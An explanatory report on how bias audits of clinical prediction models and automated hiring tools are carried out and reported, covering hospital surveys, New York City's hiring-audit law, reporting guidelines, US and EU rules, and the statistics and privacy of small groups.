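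Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested all or most models for bias rose by 13 points, while the share that tested any models rose by only one. Most of the 13-point rise therefore seems to come from hospitals that already tested some models and began testing more. The margin of error for that rise would be about 3 points if every hospital answered independently, but it is probably larger because hospitals in the same system may share models and review committees.

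A hospital that tests "most" of its models can still leave out important ones. In the 2025 survey, hospitals with at least one predictive use reported an average of five of the seven listed uses, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. A hospital could test its billing and scheduling models but not the one that predicts which patients will deteriorate.

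In 2024, 74% of hospitals said they tested at least some models for bias. Another 21% answered "don't know", even though the survey goes to the person who knows most about a hospital's health technology. That leaves about 5% that said they tested none.

The percentages don't show which groups the hospitals compared, which metric they used, or how many patients they included. A hospital that once compared accuracy for women and men counts the same as one that computes every group's false negative rate with a confidence interval. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. ONC weighted the answers for characteristics such as size, ownership and location, but hospitals with a testing programme may still have been more likely to respond.

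The University of Minnesota found that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. ONC found more local testing at larger and urban hospitals. Smaller hospitals would also find it harder to test their models well, because a hospital with fewer than 100 beds may see only a handful of cases from a minority group each year.

### Employers that posted a hiring audit

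New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to post a yearly independent audit, broken down by race and sex. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked whether 391 employers had posted audits, spending up to 30 minutes on each in October and November 2023. They looked mainly at companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs.

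Eighteen of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit (5%, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 9%).

This isn't a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to fall under the law, so two companies with the same software can reach different conclusions. A company with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided the law doesn't apply, or may have put the audit where applicants won't find it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply, and two supplied audits the students had missed.

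*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and found more audits. By November 2024 it had turned up 44 reports, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which erased the public record of the earlier audit. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

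### What the posted audits contain

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. *Null Compliance* counted impact ratios and found nine of 386 below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and all 14 combinations has 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of falling below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one.

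Audits often omit the smallest groups. City rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* found that employers had left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Many applicants are also missing from the audits. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that all the unclassified applicants belonged to one group. They then computed that group's impact ratio twice, first as if the tool had rejected all these applicants and then as if it had selected them all.

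Suppose the most selected group has a selection rate of 50%, and the tool selects 45 of 100 applicants from a second group, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not give their race. If all 20 belonged to the second group, its rate would be between 45/120 and 65/120, depending on how many of them were selected, and its ratio would be between 0.75 and 1.08. If they all belonged instead to a group with five known applicants, two of them selected, that group's ratio could be from 0.16 to 1.76.

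On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both calculations account only for uncertainty from the missing data, so sampling error would widen the ranges further.

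Some audits use no data from real applicants. About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rules allow when an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, regardless of how the tool treats real people.

The 116 audits are also not independent, because employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, for tools sold by HireVue. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. As the pymetrics records showed, ratios for pooled data can look acceptable while particular jobs have large disparities.

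### Enforcement and unpublished audits

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had identified one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

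The city relies on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller made test calls about hiring tools to the city hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

According to *Null Compliance*, several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in the city. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help an applicant who sues for discrimination, so a company's lawyers may consider it less risky not to post the audit.

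Such choices can make the tools look much fairer in the public record than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 30 of the audits show a ratio below 0.8. If 20% of the employers with good results post them but only 5% of those with bad results do, the public will see about 14 good audits and one or two bad ones, so the share of bad results will appear to be about 10% instead of 30%. Gerchick and colleagues found low ratios in posted audits, so some employers do post unfavourable results. Nobody can estimate how many others withhold them, because the city keeps no register of commissioned audits.

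## What guidelines and laws ask auditors to report

Published audits omit so much partly because few rules require more. Guidelines and laws differ on whether developers must report results by group, which metrics they must use, whether they must report uncertainty and how they should handle small groups. Several call for results by group and a few call for confidence intervals, but none sets a minimum number of cases for a group's error rate.

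### Reporting guidelines for clinical models

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main guideline for what authors should report in studies of clinical prediction models. Under item 23a of its 27-item checklist, authors should report performance "with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups". The emphasis on subgroups is new since the 2015 version.

Authors choose both the subgroups and the metrics. Item 12e requires them to list every performance measure and explain why they used it, and gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples. A paper could therefore satisfy the checklist by reporting each group's AUROC and its interval without any false negative rates. The Crohn's disease study showed that a model can have a perfect AUROC and a sensitivity of zero.

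TRIPOD+AI has no rule for small groups. Authors must justify their sample size (item 10) and give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis (item 21). If they treat each group's results as a separate analysis, readers will have the number of outcome events in each group, which is the denominator of its FNR. A separate checklist for abstracts requires confidence intervals but doesn't mention subgroups, so a doctor who reads only the abstract may not see any subgroup results.

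The checklist also covers some problems that a confidence interval can't show. Under item 8a, authors must say whether they assessed the outcome consistently across sociodemographic groups, which matters if illnesses often go undiagnosed in one group. Collins and colleagues stress that TRIPOD+AI covers reporting and is not a test of quality. A paper can therefore follow every item and still describe a model that performs badly for a minority group.

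*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging the quality of a study. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. They check, for example, whether the participants were representative and whether the sample size was reasonable. None of the 34 questions requires results by group. The guidance on fairness is in the accompanying notes, so a reviewer who relied on the questions alone could approve a study with no group results.

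Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias, which is systematic error in the performance estimates, from imprecision, the wide intervals that come from a small evaluation sample. A well-run study could have a low risk of bias but only 12 sick minority patients, with an FNR interval of 9% to 53%. A reviewer may object to the sample size, but one unfavourable answer does not automatically mean a high risk of bias. Readers therefore need the group's interval as well as the overall rating.

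STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as tests of software that detects root fractures on dental X-rays. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it keeps the core principles of the original STARD guideline and adds AI-specific topics, including the source of the data, external evaluation and fairness. STARD 2015 called for a table of test results against true diagnoses, and for accuracy estimates with a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval. It did not require a separate table for each group, although such tables would let readers calculate each group's error rates and confidence intervals.

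### Groups that disappear from the dataset

A developer can't report results for a group that the dataset no longer identifies. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 of them for people who build datasets. They warn that small groups can disappear when a curator merges them into an "other" category, ignores combinations such as age and gender, or removes people who don't fit the main categories.

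Alderman and colleagues recommend that curators list the groups in a dataset and explain any known absences. Curators should also give the proportions recorded as "unknown", "other" and "prefer not to say", and disclose any merged categories. The recommendations for developers who use the data aim to help them find and reduce bias. Alderman and colleagues call for tests of performance across groups, particularly those with worse health outcomes. They intend the recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist.

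One of their privacy safeguards could make a group audit impossible. If information such as ethnicity could identify or endanger people, curators should provide it only in aggregate. Suppose a hospital releases 1,000 patient records without ethnicity and adds that 240 of the patients belong to a minority. An auditor can't calculate the minority's FNR from this, because nothing links ethnicity to the model's errors. To allow the audit, the hospital could run the model itself and release a four-cell table for each group, if the counts are large enough to protect patients.

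### Planning for enough people in each group

TRIPOD+AI requires authors to justify their sample size but leaves the method to them. A series of papers provides a method for developers who want precise predictions in every group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), the part on outcomes that occur over time, uses a model for breast cancer recurrence as an example. Earlier criteria, which aim for an accurate overall risk and limited overfitting, give a minimum of 355 participants. The new method also estimates how uncertain each person's predicted risk would be and how often that uncertainty would put someone on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. Developers can then compare these results between groups, such as women before and after the menopause.

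*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Whittle, Riley and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous outcomes. Its example predicts how much air a child can breathe out in one second. Under the earlier criteria, 237 children would be enough, and the confidence intervals around the predictions would be 0.206 litres wide on average. Keeping every interval at most 0.3 litres wide would require 694 children. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 237 children the widest interval would be about 0.51 litres.

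Even a sample of 694 children may be too small for precise predictions about a minority group. Suppose the model includes a separate term for a group that makes up 5% of the sample, or 35 children. For a child with average characteristics for that group, the interval would be about 0.28 litres wide, compared with 0.06 litres for an average child in the majority. These intervals describe uncertainty in the model's predictions, so a developer must separately work out how many cases are needed to measure each group's error rates.

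### US medical rules

US agencies revised or proposed to revise several medical rules in 2025 and 2026, so the date of each text matters. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices test performance in relevant groups, such as those defined by age, sex and race, and report the uncertainty of their estimates. The appropriate metrics depend on the device, and the draft sets no general minimum group size. FDA guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

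Many hospital risk models never go through FDA review. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion to be more lenient toward some software that offers a single recommendation.

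A 2024 ONC rule covers predictive models supplied with certified health records software. From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 kinds of information about each model, including measures of its validity and fairness in test data. The rule let developers choose the metrics and did not require confidence intervals or a minimum group size. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the list of required information. A hospital can still require this information in a purchase contract, along with each group's denominators and confidence intervals.

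The health department's 2024 rule against discrimination in care also requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. It doesn't require them to calculate group error rates. Hospitals don't have to identify a model that uses none of those inputs, even if its errors differ greatly between groups, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

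### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is much more specific about its metric, the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores instead of selecting applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed.

The employer must publish the ratios, rates and numbers of applicants, but the audit contains no error rates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an audit with a ratio of 0.3 is still lawful. The law also doesn't require confidence intervals, but readers can calculate approximate ones from the published numbers.

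Three invented cases show how a lawful audit can hide a large disparity:

| Case | Ratio in the audit | Ratio the audit doesn't give |
|---|---|---|
| Employer relies on pooled data | 0.99 | 0.50 at this employer |
| Tool scores applicants | 1.00 | 0.33 among those interviewed |
| Group is 1.5% of applicants | None | 0.50 for the group |

In the first case, several employers share a tool. One selects 200 of its 400 White applicants but only 25 of its 100 Black applicants. The others together select half of their 20,000 White applicants and half of their 5,000 Black applicants, so the first employer's results barely change the pooled ratio. City rules let an employer rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool, and they set no minimum contribution. The pymetrics records had the same weakness when applications to many jobs were combined.

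In the second case, two groups of 1,000 applicants each have 500 people above the median score. The employer interviews only the top 10% overall, which includes 150 people from one group and 50 from the other. Comparing the groups at the median misses this disparity because the employer uses a higher threshold.

In the third case, 10,000 people apply, and the tool selects 45 of the 150 in a small group (30%) and 3,000 of the 5,000 in the most selected group (60%). The interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.39 to 0.64, well below 0.8. But the auditor may omit the ratio because the small group makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

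The 2% limit is a poor guide to reliability because it depends on a group's share of the data rather than the number of people in it. If an employer has only 100 applicants, a group of three makes up 3% and the auditor can't omit it. If the tool selects one of those three, and 30 of the 50 applicants in the group with the highest selection rate, the ratio of the two rates is 0.56, with a rough interval of 0.1 to 2.8. The auditor must therefore report this almost meaningless ratio but may omit the informative one from the larger employer.

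The 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection also use a 2% limit, but under them a difference based on small numbers may not show adverse impact. Like the four-fifths rule, this limit applies to each job separately. Better access to data would help outsiders check jobs one by one, and Bommasani and colleagues urge policymakers to create new ways to conduct independent research. Their study depended on an agreement with pymetrics that prevented the company from editing or vetoing the findings.

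### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, policing and health care. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for those groups as well as its overall expected accuracy.

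The Act does not specify metrics or a minimum group size, and it does not require confidence intervals. In a technical text, "accuracy" could mean overall accuracy, which can be equal in two groups with very different false negative rates. The Act does require the data to be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Under strict conditions, it also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias.

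The technical documentation goes to regulators and assessment bodies, not to the public, so someone rejected by a hiring tool may have no way to see the group results. New York's law at least requires employers to publish selection rates.

The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

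Providers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. Ceross and Zhu point to Article 9(2), on managing risks throughout a system's life, and Article 72(1)–(2), on collecting and analysing performance data. Monitoring could be especially useful for small groups because cases accumulate. If a hospital sees 12 sick minority patients a year and the model misses three of them each year, then after five years it has missed 15 of 60, and the 95% interval for the FNR has narrowed from 9%–53% to 16%–37%. But if the provider updates the model every year, the combined figure mixes results from five different models.

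### Colorado and federal policy on disparate impact

Colorado's broader 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Organisations using them would also have had to assess the risk of discrimination and describe their performance metrics, but the law did not specify group error rates, confidence intervals or a minimum group size. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Employers who rely on the 2024 text may miss later amendments.

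Federal policy has moved away from group comparisons. Disparate impact is the legal principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The federal employment commission then decided that by the end of September 2025 it would close pending complaints based solely on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

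These changes did not repeal the federal employment statute, which has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they are less likely to have help from a government investigator, who can demand selection data from the employer, so published group results become more important as evidence.

### Leaving small groups out or showing them

An auditor who omits small groups avoids publishing error rates that mostly reflect chance. A newspaper could base a false accusation on such a rate, and a hospital might abandon a useful model because of one. Readers also tend to notice the most extreme rates, which often come from the smallest groups.

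But a small sample can provide strong evidence of a serious failure, such as when a model misses all 12 of a group's sick patients. An auditor who excluded groups with fewer than 30 cases would hide that failure. Excluding several small groups can also leave out a large share of applicants. Ten groups that each make up 1.5% of applicants together make up 15%.

Merging small groups produces a narrower interval but can hide a high error rate in one of them. If the model misses six of 12 sick patients in one group and none of 12 in another, the merged false negative rate is 25%, although the groups' own rates are 50% and 0%. Auditors can handle the noise better by reporting each group's rate with its denominator and interval, especially if they avoid ranking groups by their measured rates.

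Privacy is a stronger reason to leave a result out. If a group contains one sick patient and the report lists one missed case, anyone who can identify that patient learns the diagnosis. The US Medicare agency's usual rule is to withhold counts from 1 to 10 in public data. In the screening example, this would hide both the three missed cases and the nine detected ones.

Publishing a confidence interval can still reveal a group's hidden count. For a group of 12, Wilson limits of 8.9% and 53.2% can come only from three missed cases. Removing the group's row may not hide the count either. If the report gives the totals and every other group's results, a reader can find the missing counts by subtraction. The errors for the 1,064 remaining COMPAS defendants were found this way.

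Publishing only that the count is between 1 and 10 would protect the patients better, but with sampling error the FNR could then be anywhere from about 1% to 95%. The five-year total of 15 missed and 45 detected cases would meet the Medicare threshold and give a useful interval, but patients shouldn't have to wait five years for someone to notice a failure. The threshold restricts only what the hospital publishes, so its safety committee can still see the full table each year. In the public report, the hospital can name the group and state that its result is withheld for privacy.
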